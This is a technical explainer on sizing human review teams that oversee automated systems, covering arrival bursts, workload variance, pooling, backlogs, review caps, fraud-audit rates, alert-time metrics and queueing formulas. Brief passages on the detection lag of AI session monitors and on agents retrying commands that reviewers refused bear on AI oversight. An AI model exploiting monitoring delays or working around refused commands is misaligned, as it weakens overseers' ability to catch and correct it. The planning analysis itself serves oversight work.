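A busyness factor of 1.2 adds three investigations to an average day. A software fault that puts the wrong bank details on some claims could add ten, which at 120 minutes each would take 20 hours and raise the day's work from 58.6 hours to 78.6. If such a fault happened once every 20 working days, it would add one hour a day on average, so a planner who spread the work evenly would hardly notice it.

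Emergency call centres have good data on bursts because several people often report the same fire or accident. L'Ecuyer, Gustavsson and Olsson (2018), in *Modeling Bursts in the Arrival Process to an Emergency Call Center*, studied Sweden's emergency number, which receives about six calls a minute. They found 984 rescue events in six months that each produced at least five calls, and the bursts lasted ten minutes on average. A single event can trigger more than 40 calls in under two minutes, compared with about 12 normally for the whole country. They could identify the bursts because staff had recorded an event number with each call. An oversight team that wants to model bursts should likewise give linked cases a shared incident number.

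In their model, the first call starts a burst and further calls arrive at the rate

λ(t) = A e^(−Bt), for t between 0 and C

A is the starting rate, B sets how fast the rate falls (or rises, if B is negative), and C is the length of the burst. All three vary at random from burst to burst. The expected number of calls after the first is A(1 − e^(−BC))/B. For the software fault, a starting rate of 4.6 investigations an hour, with B at 0.5 and C at eight hours, gives about nine more investigations, most of them in the first few hours. The model doesn't include the quiet spells that the researchers saw in some bursts, for instance when people inside a building noticed a fire well before anyone outside.

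The workload from a burst also depends on what counts as one case. Investigating each of the forty claims with the same bank account separately would take staff 80 hours, but a single merged investigation might take three or four. The simulation needs the merging rule that staff actually use and the time that passes before somebody notices the link, because until then the claims are forty separate cases.

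A planner who adds bursts should take the burst days out of the log before estimating the busyness factor. Otherwise the simulation counts the same variation twice.

### Drift and changes to the routing system

Drift is a lasting change in the arrivals. For example, growth of 2% a month raises 1,000 cases a day to 1,268 after a year. The work rises from 58.6 hours to 74.3 if the route shares stay the same, though they often won't.

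Suppose the operation installs a new version of its model, and the total stays at 1,000 cases a day. Auto-handling falls from 850 cases to 820, while human review rises to 125, policy review to 30 and investigation to 25. The automated share falls only from 85% to 82%, but the work grows by 42%, to 83 hours a day. The ten extra investigations account for most of this increase, which a manager tracking only the total number of cases would miss.

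The shares can also change when the organisation has changed nothing. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested a security design whose first filter was supposed to pass about 10% of new programs to a sandbox, an isolated environment for examining suspicious software. The filter passed on far fewer when it had already seen software built with the same tools, but it passed on 30% of the harmless files when the tools were unfamiliar. A sandbox is automated and can absorb some of this increase. If a filter in front of human reviewers went from 10% to 30%, the number of cases sent to them would triple without any extra arrivals.

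A stricter threshold can increase the volume as well. If reviewers refuse 22 of an AI agent's commands in a day and the agent tries an alternative each time, those refusals create another 22 cases. Callers to call centres similarly give up and redial, and ignoring these repeat calls can considerably underestimate arrivals, according to Ibrahim and colleagues' 2015 survey. The program should create these cases during the run, after each refusal, because their number depends on what the simulated reviewers decide.

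### Replay, resampling and synthesis

Instead of generating arrivals, a planner with good logs could replay the recorded cases through the simulation in their original order. Replay keeps every pattern in the log, including ones nobody has noticed. For instance, calls at the bank lasted longer at busy times, and Brown and colleagues concluded that the mix of customers was different then. A simulation that drew arrivals and handling times separately would miss this pattern.

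But a log contains only one history. A planner can use it to estimate how a different staffing plan would have performed last spring, but not how often a spring that bad will recur. The log also reflects the old routing rule. Cases that the system decided alone have no recorded review times, so a planner who tests a new threshold on old cases has to supply them.

Resampling creates many histories by drawing days from the log at random and stringing them together. The program should draw whole days, because drawing individual cases would scatter the forty linked claims across the year. Preferably, it should draw whole weeks, to keep runs of busy days together. Even then, no simulated day can be busier than the busiest day in the log. If a serious fault happens on one day in 100, a 60-day log has a 55% chance of containing none, and resampling from such a log will never produce one.

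Synthetic arrivals can include a fault that has never happened, twice the volume or a model that the organisation has not yet installed. But they contain only the patterns that the planner puts in, so they need to be compared with real data. Canale did this for a synthetic security operation modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 415,040 events a day. The simulated computing tasks ended in ways that closely matched a real Google log, but the simulated people were far too similar in how active they were. They scored 0.05 on the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone is equally active, against 0.25 to 0.70 in the reference data. When Canale repeated the comparison of detection methods with more varied people, the ranking of the methods did not change. Staffing results might be less robust, because a few very active people can produce the clusters of cases that overload a team.

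Canale's simulator also has switches that each change one thing, such as adding a product launch or a holiday. The additions use their own random numbers, so the rest of the simulated world stays identical, event for event. A planner who adds the ten-investigation fault in this way can be sure any difference in arrivals comes from the fault.

A planner can combine the methods by replaying real weeks and adding synthetic bursts, which keeps the everyday patterns and tests the team against something new. Changing the volume of a real log takes more care. To halve it, the program can keep each case with a probability of one half, as in thinning. Doubling it by copying every case makes each case arrive at the same moment as its copy, so two reviewers are always needed at once. Overlaying two different Tuesdays avoids the duplicates, but a very busy Tuesday will usually be paired with a more ordinary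 one, so the doubled log will have too few extreme days.

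## Counting analyst hours and days over capacity

Suppose the invented operation has 11 analysts with six productive hours a day each, giving it a daily capacity of 66 hours. An average day brings 58.6 hours of work, so utilisation is 89% and the team has 7.4 hours to spare. Four extra investigations would use up those spare hours. To estimate how often the work exceeds 66 hours, a planner needs the variance of a day's work as well as its mean.

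### The mean and variance of a day's work

The work on one route is the sum of a random number of handling times, each of which is also random. Banks face the same problem when they estimate a year's losses from fraud and errors, and Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, sets out the formulas. If N is the number of cases in a day, X is the handling time of one case, and the two are independent, then

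mean work = E[N] × E[X]

variance of work = E[N] × Var(X) + Var(N) × E[X]²

Here E means the average. The first part of the variance exists because some cases take longer than others, and the second because some days bring more cases. Under Poisson arrivals the variance of N equals its mean, λ, so the two parts combine:

variance of work = λ × (Var(X) + E[X]²) = λ × E[X²]

The planner therefore calculates the variance by multiplying the average number of cases by the mean of the squared handling times. With the CV of 1 assumed earlier, this mean square is twice the square of the mean. For investigations, the mean square is 2 × 120² = 28,800, so 15 investigations a day give a variance of 432,000 square minutes. The routes receive independent Poisson streams, so their variances add.

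| Work | Cases a day (invented) | Minutes each (invented) | Minutes a day | Variance (square minutes) | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits | 17 | 5 | 85 | 850 | 0.2% |
| Human review | 110 | 8 | 880 | 14,080 | 2.9% |
| Policy review | 25 | 30 | 750 | 45,000 | 9.1% |
| Investigation | 15 | 120 | 1,800 | 432,000 | 87.8% |
| Total | 167 | | 3,515 | 491,930 | |

The standard deviation is the square root of 491,930, which is 701 minutes or 11.7 hours. Investigations take 51% of the hours but cause 88% of the variance, because the formula squares the handling time. Doubling the number of human reviews would raise the mean by nearly 15 hours but barely change the standard deviation.

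The longer formula is still useful when arrivals aren't Poisson. If investigations come in groups of five, with three groups on an average day, the variance of the daily count is 75 instead of 15. The variance of the whole day's work then rises to about 1.36 million square minutes and the standard deviation to 19.4 hours, while the mean stays the same.

### The chance of an overrun day

The sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a normal distribution, so a planner can use one for a first estimate. Capacity is 7.4 hours, or 0.63 standard deviations, above the mean. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than that 26% of the time, so the operation would go over capacity about one working day in four, even though it has enough staff for the average day.

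That figure leaves out the random daily factor, which makes all routes busier or quieter together. The factor increases the variance of a day's work by the square of the mean work times the factor's variance. If the factor has a standard deviation of 0.2, the increase is 3,515² × 0.04, or about 494,000 square minutes, which almost exactly doubles the variance. The standard deviation of a day's work rises to 16.6 hours and the chance of an overrun to 33%.

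The increase looks modest because the team was already close to its limit. With 13 analysts instead of 11, the same factor would raise the chance of an overrun from 5% to 12%. Planners who ignore this factor will misjudge the risk most when a team seems to have plenty of spare capacity.

A weekly average also hides the worst day. Mondays in the invented operation are 20% busier than average and have 70.3 hours of work, more than the team can do. Even without the random factor, 63% of Mondays overrun, compared with 18% of other weekdays. Moving some capacity to Mondays might help more than adding the same number of hours across the week.

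Capacity also varies. If one analyst is ill, the team has 60 hours and the chance of an overrun on an average day rises from 26% to 45%. A planner who uses the hours on the rota, rather than the hours of the analysts who turn up, will underestimate the chance of an overrun.

### Where the normal approximation is rough

A bell curve is symmetrical, but a day's work is skewed to the right because a few investigations take most of a day. The usual measure of this is skewness, which is zero for a symmetrical distribution. For Poisson arrivals, Shevchenko's formula is

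skewness = Σ λE[X³] / (Σ λE[X²])^(3/2)

where the sums run over the routes. Lognormal handling times with a CV of 1 have a mean cube of eight times the cube of the mean, and the skewness of the day's work comes to 0.62.

One correction replaces the normal distribution with a shifted gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with the same mean, variance and skewness as the day's work. It lowers the estimated chance of an overrun from 26% to about 24%, or from 33% to about 30% with the daily factor. The normal approximation therefore slightly overstates how often the team overruns, but it understates how heavy the worst days are. The busiest day in 100 brings 86 hours of work under the normal curve and 91 under the gamma curve. Days with more than 90 hours are over three times as frequent under the gamma curve.

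The approximation gets worse when handling times vary more. If investigations had a CV of 2, the skewness would be about 2.7 and neither curve would be reliable. Shevchenko tested both on 100 expected events a year with lognormal sizes. The gamma curve did better than the normal when the sizes had a CV of about 1.3, but both performed badly in the tail when the CV was about 7.3. With sizes that variable, a very high total usually comes from one very large event, so the chance of exceeding a very high level is close to the expected number of events times the chance that a single event exceeds it.

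Seri and Choirat (2015), in *Comparison of Approximations for Compound Poisson Processes*, compared 15 approximations of this kind. A planner with a computer can use a simulation instead. The program draws the number of cases on each route, draws a handling time for each case, adds up the minutes, and repeats this for thousands of simulated days. The share of those days above 66 hours estimates how often the workload will exceed capacity. With 10,000 days, the margin of error on a figure near 26% is less than one percentage point. The formulas are still useful for checking the program, which probably contains a mistake if it gives 40% for the same inputs.

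### One shared team or three specialist teams

The calculation so far assumes that any analyst can do any work, but many organisations have separate teams. Suppose the operation divides its 66 hours between three teams in proportion to their average work, and gives the audits to the reviewers. Each team's utilisation is then 89%, as before.

| Team | Work (hours) | Capacity (hours) | Spare hours | Standard deviation (hours) | Chance of overrun |
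| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human review and audits | 16.1 | 18.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 16% |
| Policy review | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 33% |
| Investigation | 30.0 | 33.8 | 3.8 | 11.0 | 36% |
| One shared team | 58.6 | 66.0 | 7.4 | 11.7 | 26% |

These figures use the normal approximation and leave out the daily factor. The reviewers exceed their capacity least often because they handle many short cases, whose variations largely cancel out. The investigators have nearly twice as many spare hours as the reviewers, but the standard deviation of their workload is more than five times as large.

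The chance that all three teams stay within their hours is 0.84 × 0.67 × 0.64, or 36%, so at least one team overruns on 64% of days, compared with 26% for the shared team. These percentages slightly exaggerate the difference, since some of those overruns are small. Separation roughly doubles the average daily excess of new work over capacity, from 1.9 hours in the shared team to 3.7 hours across the separate teams.

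Pooling helps because a busy day for investigators is often an ordinary or quiet day for reviewers. The three teams have 7.4 spare hours in total whether or not they are pooled, but the standard deviation of their combined work is 11.7 hours, compared with 16.5 for the sum of their separate standard deviations. In separate teams, a reviewer with two spare hours cannot use them to shorten the investigators' queue. *Optimal Partition for Multi-Type Queueing System* (2021) describes this gain as an economy of scale that leaves staff idle less often.

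The benefit is smaller when all the routes are busy together. With the daily factor, at least one team overruns on about 60% of days, slightly less than before because the bad days coincide. But all three overrun on about 10% of days instead of 2%, and on those days no team has time to help another.

Separate teams also need whole numbers of analysts. To keep up with their average work, the reviewers need three analysts and the policy staff need three. The investigators need six, because five would supply exactly the 30 hours that investigations require, which leaves no room for variation, and their backlog would tend to grow without limit. That makes 12 analysts, but the operation has 11. Although the operation has 7.4 hours to spare in total, all three teams can keep up only if at least one analyst works in two of them.

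### What cross-training would cost

A shared team needs analysts who can do all three jobs, and they need time to learn and maintain those skills. If each analyst spends two hours a week on this, capacity falls from 66 to 61.6 hours a day, and the team overruns on 40% of days instead of 26%. The organisation may also have to pay more for staff who can investigate fraud as well as review payslips.

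Generalists may also be slower than specialists. If every case took 10% longer, daily work would rise to 64.4 hours, utilisation to 98% and the chance of an overrun to 45%. The overrun would average 4.4 hours a day, compared with 3.7 hours for separate teams. In this example, pooling loses its advantage once generalists are about 8% slower. A planner should therefore time a few cross-trained analysts before assuming they work as fast as specialists.

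Partial cross-training may provide much of the benefit. *Queuing with future information* (2012) describes an earlier result for a model with many separate servers and some shared capacity that can help any of them. When the system was nearly full, sharing even a small fraction of the capacity greatly shortened the queues. The invented operation could have three reviewers, two policy analysts, five investigators and one analyst trained for both policy review and investigation. Policy review and investigation together need 42.5 hours a day, and the eight people who can do that work supply 48, so the plan is workable with one cross-trained analyst.

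Pooling can also make people with simple cases wait longer if everyone joins the same queue. *One at a Time?* (2026), which concerns emergency departments, cites research from 2012 showing that separate fast-track and main streams can reduce the wait for patients with less urgent needs. In a single first-come, first-served queue, an eight-minute review might wait behind several two-hour investigations. An organisation can avoid this and still share staff, for instance by giving reviews their own queue and letting investigators help when it grows.

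### Work carried into the next day

An overrun leaves work for the next morning, and the daily probabilities ignore it. The rule for carrying it over is

tomorrow's backlog = max(0, today's backlog + new work − capacity)

where both backlogs are measured at the start of the day. The backlog can't fall below zero. Suppose the week starts with no backlog and brings 52, 71, 80, 60 and 55 hours of work:

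| Day | Backlog at start (hours) | New work (hours) | Overrun day? | Backlog at end (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 0 | 52 | No | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 71 | Yes | 5 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 80 | Yes | 19 |
| Thursday | 19 | 60 | No | 13 |
| Friday | 13 | 55 | No | 2 |

New work exceeds the team's capacity on two days, but four days end with a backlog. The team has 330 hours for the week's 318 hours of work, but 14 go unused on Monday because there isn't enough to do. Those hours would have cleared the backlog by Friday. A weekly total would hide the backlog, since it shows 12 hours to spare.

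The same thing happens over longer periods. If days are independent and the work is roughly normally distributed, the shared team overruns on 26% of days but has a backlog on about 38% of evenings, and the average backlog is about four hours. With a new daily factor each morning, the team has a backlog on about half of evenings, and the average backlog rises to between ten and eleven hours. The factor increases the chance of an overrun by a quarter but more than doubles the average backlog. If busy days also cluster, as they do in real call data, the backlog will be larger still, because the team has fewer quiet days between them to catch up.

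An operation should therefore report both the overrun rate and the backlog. It should report the backlog separately in hours and in cases, since a 19-hour queue could be about 140 human reviews or nine or ten investigations.

The rule assumes that staff eventually do all the work. If cases expire overnight, the program should remove them from the backlog and count them separately. Otherwise a team that lets cases expire can appear to recover quickly. The program should also count overtime as extra capacity on the day staff work it.

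### Capping the hours that reviewers work

When work exceeds capacity, the organisation can let cases wait or ask reviewers to hurry. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes a rule against hurrying for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which may receive far more submissions as people use AI to write them. The institution caps the total time its reviewers spend on review in each period at K, such as 100 hours a week. Reviewers take submissions in order of entry, and a submission counts as finished only after a review of the required depth. Submissions left when the hours run out carry over to the next period, under the same rule as in the table above.

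Naito proves three things about this arrangement. The first is that review time never exceeds K, however many submissions arrive, because reviewers stop when they reach the cap. This holds even when the institution underestimates how long submissions will take, since the cap applies to the time reviewers actually spend. If the institution instead admitted work until its estimated time reached K and required staff to finish it all, an underestimate would push them over the limit.

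The second result is that the backlog cannot exceed its starting level plus B hours if the work admitted never exceeds capacity by more than B hours over any run of consecutive periods. In the five-day example, the worst run is Tuesday and Wednesday, when new work exceeds capacity by 5 and 14 hours. B is therefore 19, which equals the highest backlog in the table. The cap protects the reviewers' time but does not by itself limit how long people in the queue wait for a decision. If the work admitted exceeds capacity on average over the long run, both the backlog and the wait grow without bound.

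The third result is that if demand grows by a constant percentage and capacity stays fixed, the institution can keep the backlog bounded only by admitting an ever smaller share of what arrives. If the invented operation's work grows by 2% a month, it passes the 11 analysts' capacity of 66 hours a day after six months. Hiring a twelfth analyst delays that by a little over four months. After five years, the operation faces 192 hours of work a day, and 11 analysts can handle only 34% of it.

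Naito suggests limiting the number of submissions per verified person. Submissions beyond that limit, or of unusual length or complexity, would require extra time from a verified person. Naito gives waiting at an office as an example to show that such a requirement is possible, but does not recommend it as it stands. A score based on countable features, such as pages and references, would identify long or complex submissions without anyone judging the content. In a simulation with 100,000 sets of assumed inputs, this scheme delayed the year in which work first exceeded capacity by a median of three years, compared with adding review capacity alone. If submitters learned to evade the score within about six years, the scheme did better than added capacity alone in fewer than half of the cases. Naito presents the results as consequences of the assumed ranges, and nobody has yet tried the full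 design.

Whether an organisation can limit admissions depends on where its cases come from. A company can slow down its own AI agents when reviewers fall behind. A benefits office may have no right to refuse or delay claims, so a cap would mainly make the shortage visible. That is still better than requiring staff to clear every claim by Friday without knowing how carefully they read them.

### Variable workloads in a fraud study

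Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, examines how much the workload varies when staff also audit automated decisions. The system in the study can approve or block transactions automatically only when random audits provide enough evidence that errors are below a set limit, and it sends the rest to analysts. Audits of automated decisions count towards the same workload as manual decisions.

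Deng tested the method on three public datasets, with simulated audits whose results arrived three periods late. A period was a day for the e-commerce payments, an hour for the card transactions and one of the dataset's own time steps for the blockchain transactions. The calculation below assumes no change in risk between the audits and the current decision. The last two columns show how often the workload exceeded an illustrative limit of 30% or 50% of the events in a period:

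| Dataset | Mean workload (share of events) | 95th percentile | Periods above 30% | Periods above 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E-commerce payments | 24.1% | 32.4% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Card transactions | 46.0% | 100% | 55.8% | 40.8% |
| Blockchain transactions | 43.1% | 54.8% | 99.2% | 10.8% |

The e-commerce result shows most clearly why planning with an average is risky. The mean is well below 30%, yet about one period in 11 exceeds the limit. The other two datasets have means above 30%, so frequent overruns are expected there.

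The card and blockchain results show why the spread matters. Their means differ by only three percentage points, but the card workload would exceed a 50% limit almost four times as often. This is partly because the card test lasted only 24 hours, and analysts had to review every transaction until the system had collected enough evidence to start automating, at about the seventh hour on average. An organisation that launches such a system needs temporary staff for this phase, and first-day figures would be a poor guide to an ordinary day.

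In a separate experiment on the e-commerce payments, Deng varied the audit rate and again delayed the results by three periods. The total workload first fell and then rose. If a share A of events is automated and staff audit a share q of those, the workload is (1 − A) + qA. Solving this for A splits Deng's totals into manual decisions and audits:

| Audit rate | Total workload (Deng) | Manual decisions (calculated) | Audits of automated decisions (calculated) |
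| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 37.6% | 10.9% | 26.7% |

At a 5% audit rate, the audits provide too little evidence, so many transactions stay with the analysts. Raising the rate to 10% adds 4.7 percentage points of audits but removes 8.5 points of manual decisions. Going from 10% to 20% adds another 9.1 points of audits and removes only 2.8 points of manual decisions, because the system already automates most of what it safely can. The workload is therefore lowest at 10% among the four rates tested, though the true minimum might be at 8% or 13%. The best rate also depends on the data and on how long audit results take to arrive. When results arrived immediately, the other two datasets had their lowest workload at a 20% audit rate.

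Deng counts every audit and every manual decision as one review and does not model handling times, shifts or queues. This can change which policy appears to take less work. If an audit takes five minutes and a human review takes eight, as in the invented operation, the four audit rates would take about 205, 160, 183 and 221 minutes per 100 transactions. The 10% rate is still the best, but 20% takes less time than 5% even though it requires more reviews.

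The study also sets its limits as shares of the events in each period, so the permitted number of reviews rises automatically on a busy day, while staff hours don't. If a team can review 300 cases a day and analysts must see 24% of transactions, the team can handle 1,000 transactions but not 1,300, which would require 312 reviews. Both days would be under a 30% limit if measured as percentages, as Deng does. The study also doesn't carry unfinished reviews into the next period.

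An organisation that wants to test a higher audit rate should convert it into analyst hours. In the invented operation, auditing 10% of auto-handled cases instead of 2% would add 68 audits and 5.7 hours of work a day. Utilisation would rise to 97% and the chance of an overrun from 26% to 44%, before the daily factor. The extra audits would save as many hours as they take only if their evidence allowed the system to take over about 45 of the 110 daily human reviews. They might still be worth doing for the errors they catch, but the operation would need to find the hours elsewhere.

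## Calculating median and tail time-to-alert

A backlog of 19 hours does not show how long any one case has waited or how long a serious problem went unreported. Suppose a software fault makes the benefits office's system pay a wrong amount at 09:00. An automated check flags the payment at 09:20. A reviewer opens the case at 10:05, recognises the error at 10:12 and alerts the payments manager at 10:30. The time-to-alert is 90 minutes, made up of 20 minutes of detection lag, 45 of waiting, 7 of handling and 18 of notification. It excludes the hour the manager then takes to stop the faulty payments.

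Extra reviewers would shorten only the 45 minutes of waiting, because the detection lag depends on when the automated check runs. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's reporting that its monitors read an agent's full session within about 30 minutes after it ends. If an agent misbehaves in the first minute of a three-hour session, such a monitor might not flag it for three and a half hours.

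A planner can add the averages of the four parts to get the average total, but can't do the same with medians or 95th percentiles. For example, if two independent stages each last 60 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, each has a median of 42 minutes and a 95th percentile of 180. Their total has a median of 101 minutes, which is more than the 83 minutes from adding the two medians. The total's 95th percentile is 285 minutes, less than the 359 from adding the two 95th percentiles, because a case that is very slow at one stage is seldom very slow at the other. A simulation should therefore record the total time for each case and calculate the median and 95th percentile from those totals.

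### Clocks that start and stop at different points

Organisations publish several measures of delay, and similar names can hide large differences. Applied to the faulty payment, they give anything from 7 to 150 minutes:

| Measure | Starts when | Stops when | Minutes in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review time | A reviewer opens the case | The reviewer decides | 7 |
| Time to acknowledge | The system raises a signal | An investigation begins | 45 |
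| Turnaround time at Facebook | The case enters a queue | Someone makes the final decision | 52 |
| Total time for alert investigation | The alert reaches the security team's database | The analyst finishes investigating | 52 |
| Time to action | A user creates the content | Someone makes the decision | 72 |
| Time-to-alert | The problem arises | A reviewer tells someone able to act | 90 |
| Turnaround time at Snapchat | The company detects the problem or receives a report | Staff or software take the last enforcement action | 130 |
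| Time-to-review-and-patch | An AI agent acts | Staff fix the problem | 150 |

The terms "review time" and "time to action" come from *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide by the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). It also defines response time as the time from report to decision, and notes that most of it is usually spent in queues. TSPA's *Common Types of Data in Trust & Safety* warns that "review time" sometimes includes time in queues too.

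The Facebook definition comes from *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes the company's simulator for its moderation queues. If two people report the same post at different times, Facebook may create two jobs and time each separately. A job can therefore have a turnaround of ten minutes even if the post has been online for a day.

Snap's *Transparency Report Glossary* measures the time from when the company, which runs Snapchat, first receives a report to the last enforcement action after any repeat reviews. In its report for the first half of 2024, Snap also measured from when its own tools detected a violation. The figures omit violations that staff wrongly clear, because these have no enforcement action. Snap has published medians ranging from one minute for spam to 27 minutes for hate speech, but software handles some of these cases, so the medians are a poor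 guide to how fast human reviewers get through a queue.

Security teams have a similar naming problem, because the abbreviation TTA refers to two different measures. Datadog's *Security operational metrics*, documentation for a commercial monitoring product, defines time to acknowledge as the time from the signal to the start of an investigation. Researchers also use total time for alert investigation, which is the wait in the queue plus the analyst's work. *Machine Learning and Optimization Framework for Efficient Alert Management* (Ghadermazi, Shah and Jajodia, 2024) describes a first inspection that takes a few minutes and a second that can take hours or days. An analyst who escalates an attack after the first inspection may therefore have raised the alert days before the investigation ends.

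The time-to-review-and-patch that Pistillo and colleagues propose covers the longest interval. They describe it as the time people take to review and fix flagged issues, but it starts at the agent's action, so a slow automated monitor would lengthen it even if staff responded at once. Published data fall well short of this measure. Anthropic has reported that reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript's creation, but that figure excludes the time taken to fix anything.

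A median alone can hide a long tail. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* covers reports of high-risk content that partner organisations send to the company. The median turnaround was 0.87 days in the second quarter of 2024, but 19% of cases took more than five days. An exponential distribution with the same median would put only about 2% of cases above five days. Over the previous two years, the median fell by 15% while the share of cases over five days fell by more than a third, from 31%, so the median alone would have understated the improvement.

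### Little's law

The average number of cases waiting and the average wait are linked by a simple rule, called Little's law:

average number waiting = arrival rate × average wait

If 13.75 cases arrive an hour and ten are waiting on average, the average wait is 10/13.75 hours, or about 44 minutes. This calculation uses Little's law, which holds for any pattern of arrivals, any spread of handling times and any number of reviewers. It applies only if the queue doesn't keep growing and all three quantities refer to the same cases over the same long period.

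Little's law is a good way to check a log. If the team's dashboard shows ten cases waiting on average but its log gives an average wait of 15 minutes, at least one of those figures is wrong. The log might start a new clock whenever someone reopens a case, or it might leave out cases that expire. The law also works with little data. If Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts a week and each waits less than a week, fewer than 50 of the transcripts they will review are waiting on average.

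Little's law gives only averages, so it can give the same result for a queue where every case waits 44 minutes and one where most wait five minutes and a few wait all day.

### The Erlang C formula

Erlang C, a queueing formula that call centres have long used, gives percentiles. It assumes Poisson arrivals, exponentially distributed handling times, a fixed number of reviewers and a single first-come, first-served queue. Different priority rules would change the percentiles.

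Suppose the invented operation's 110 daily human reviews arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, at λ = 13.75 an hour. Each takes 8 minutes on average, so one reviewer finishes μ = 7.5 an hour. The exponential distribution has a CV of 1, the same as the lognormal times assumed earlier. Let c be the number of staffed posts, meaning desks that always have someone working at them. The calculation has four steps:

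1. Find the average number of busy reviewers, a = λ/μ = 1.83.
2. Calculate A = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!, which for two posts is 2.83.
3. Calculate B = (a^c/c!) × c/(c − a), which for two posts is 20.17.
4. Divide B by A + B to get the chance that a new case has to wait, P = 0.877.

The chance of waiting longer than t hours is then

P × e^(−(cμ − λ)t)

Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the median wait, and setting it to 0.05 gives the 95th percentile. The average wait is P/(cμ − λ). With two posts, cμ − λ is 1.25 cases an hour, so the 95th percentile is ln(0.877/0.05)/1.25 = 2.29 hours, or 137 minutes.

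| Staffing | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Average wait | Median wait | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two posts | 92% | 88% | 42 min | 27 min | 137 min |
| Three posts | 61% | 37% | 2.5 min | 0 | 14 min |
| Twenty posts, ten times the cases | 92% | 61% | 3 min | 1 min | 12 min |

With three posts, 63% of cases arrive when a reviewer is free, so the median wait is zero. The third post takes eight analyst hours a day and reduces the 95th percentile by about two hours. Staffing all three posts for eight hours a day takes four analysts, because each analyst has six productive hours a day.

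The last row shows why a utilisation target needs to account for team size. With twenty reviewers at 92% utilisation, the average wait is three minutes, because somebody finishes a case about every 24 seconds. With two reviewers at the same utilisation, the average wait is 42 minutes.

Large teams still reach a point where a little extra work causes long delays. In one simulated example, Makhijani and colleagues moved a queue to reviewers in Texas, which increased the work by 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours against a capacity of 1,660. Utilisation rose from 96.4% to 99.6%, but average turnaround rose about sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds. Facebook uses a simulator for such questions because its arrival rates change and its capacity doesn't always match the work, so the standard formulas don't apply.

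The percentiles in the table measure how long cases wait before a reviewer opens them, whether or not the reviewer then recognises the problem. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the problems they see and nobody ever finds the rest, reviewers must open 83% of the cases to find half of all problems. With two posts, this takes 80 minutes instead of 27, excluding handling time. The 95th percentile is undefined because 40% of the problems never lead to an alert. Cases still unfinished when measurement ends also need separate treatment.

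### Why an eight-hour day may not reach these values

Erlang C describes a queue that has run under the same conditions for a long time. A queue that starts empty at 09:00 takes time to reach its long-run level, and takes longer when the system is close to capacity. A rough measure of this time is 1/(√(cμ) − √λ)² hours. It is just under an hour for three posts, so the queue settles before lunch, but 37 hours, or more than four working days, for two.

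If the two reviewers start each morning with an empty queue, perhaps because colleagues cleared the leftovers on overtime, the formula overestimates the waits. By a rough calculation, the average queue is then about two-thirds of its long-run level at closing time and about half over the whole day.

If unfinished cases carry over to the next day, the queue approaches its long-run level after several days, but the resulting waits count only working hours. With two posts, an average of between nine and ten cases, or 9% of the day's reviews, are still waiting at closing time. Each waits another 16 hours until morning. The 95th percentile is therefore 137 minutes if nights are excluded and more than 16 hours if they are included. With three posts, about one case in 190 waits overnight.

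On a day 20% busier than average, 16.5 reviews arrive an hour and two posts can finish only 15. The queue grows by about 12 cases over the day, and Erlang C gives no result. Averaging the formula's results over busy and quiet days doesn't solve this, because the overloaded days have no result to include.

### Variable handling times

Erlang C assumes exponential handling times. For a single reviewer, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average wait for any distribution of handling times, as long as arrivals are Poisson:

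average wait = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(1 + CV²)/2] × mean handling time

Here ρ is utilisation. Suppose one reviewer receives six cases an hour and spends an average of 8 minutes on each, so ρ is 0.8 and the first bracket is 4. If every case takes exactly 8 minutes, the average wait is 16 minutes. If review times have a CV of 1, the average wait rises to 32 minutes, and with a CV of 2 it rises to 80, even though the reviewer's average daily workload is unchanged.

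Variation lengthens waits because a new case is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. If every review takes 8 minutes, a case that arrives in the middle of one waits 4 minutes on average for it to finish. With a CV of 1, the remaining time averages 8 minutes, and with a CV of 2 it averages 20. The rest of the formula follows from Little's law. A new case waits for the current review to finish, if there is one, and for every case ahead of it. The number ahead is λ times the average wait, so the cases ahead take up ρ times the average wait. That gives

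average wait = ρ × (average remaining time) + ρ × (average wait)

and solving for the average wait produces the formula.

The effect is strongest when one person handles short and long cases in order of arrival. Suppose an analyst receives only short reviews, four an hour, which take 8 minutes on average with a CV of 1. The reviews wait nine minutes on average. Adding one two-hour investigation every ten hours, also with a CV of 1, raises utilisation from 53% to 73% and the average wait to 106 minutes. If the same amount of extra work arrived as short reviews, the average wait would rise only to 22 minutes.

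Bursts of arrivals also lengthen the queue. Kingman's approximation, which works best when the reviewer is busy most of the time, replaces the 1 in (1 + CV²)/2 with the squared CV of the gaps between arrivals, which is 1 for a Poisson process. If bursts raised this squared CV to 4, cases for the reviewer with six cases an hour and a CV of 1 would wait an average of 80 minutes instead of 32.

### When faster handling makes the queue slower

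An AI tool that drafts answers for people to check can reduce the average handling time and still make cases wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show how with a mathematical model. In their example, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation (a squared CV of 0.10). With AI assistance, a person spends half an hour checking the draft, but 15% of tasks contain an error that gets past the check and needs about 2.3 hours of rework. The average falls to 0.85 hours, but the squared CV rises to 1.25.

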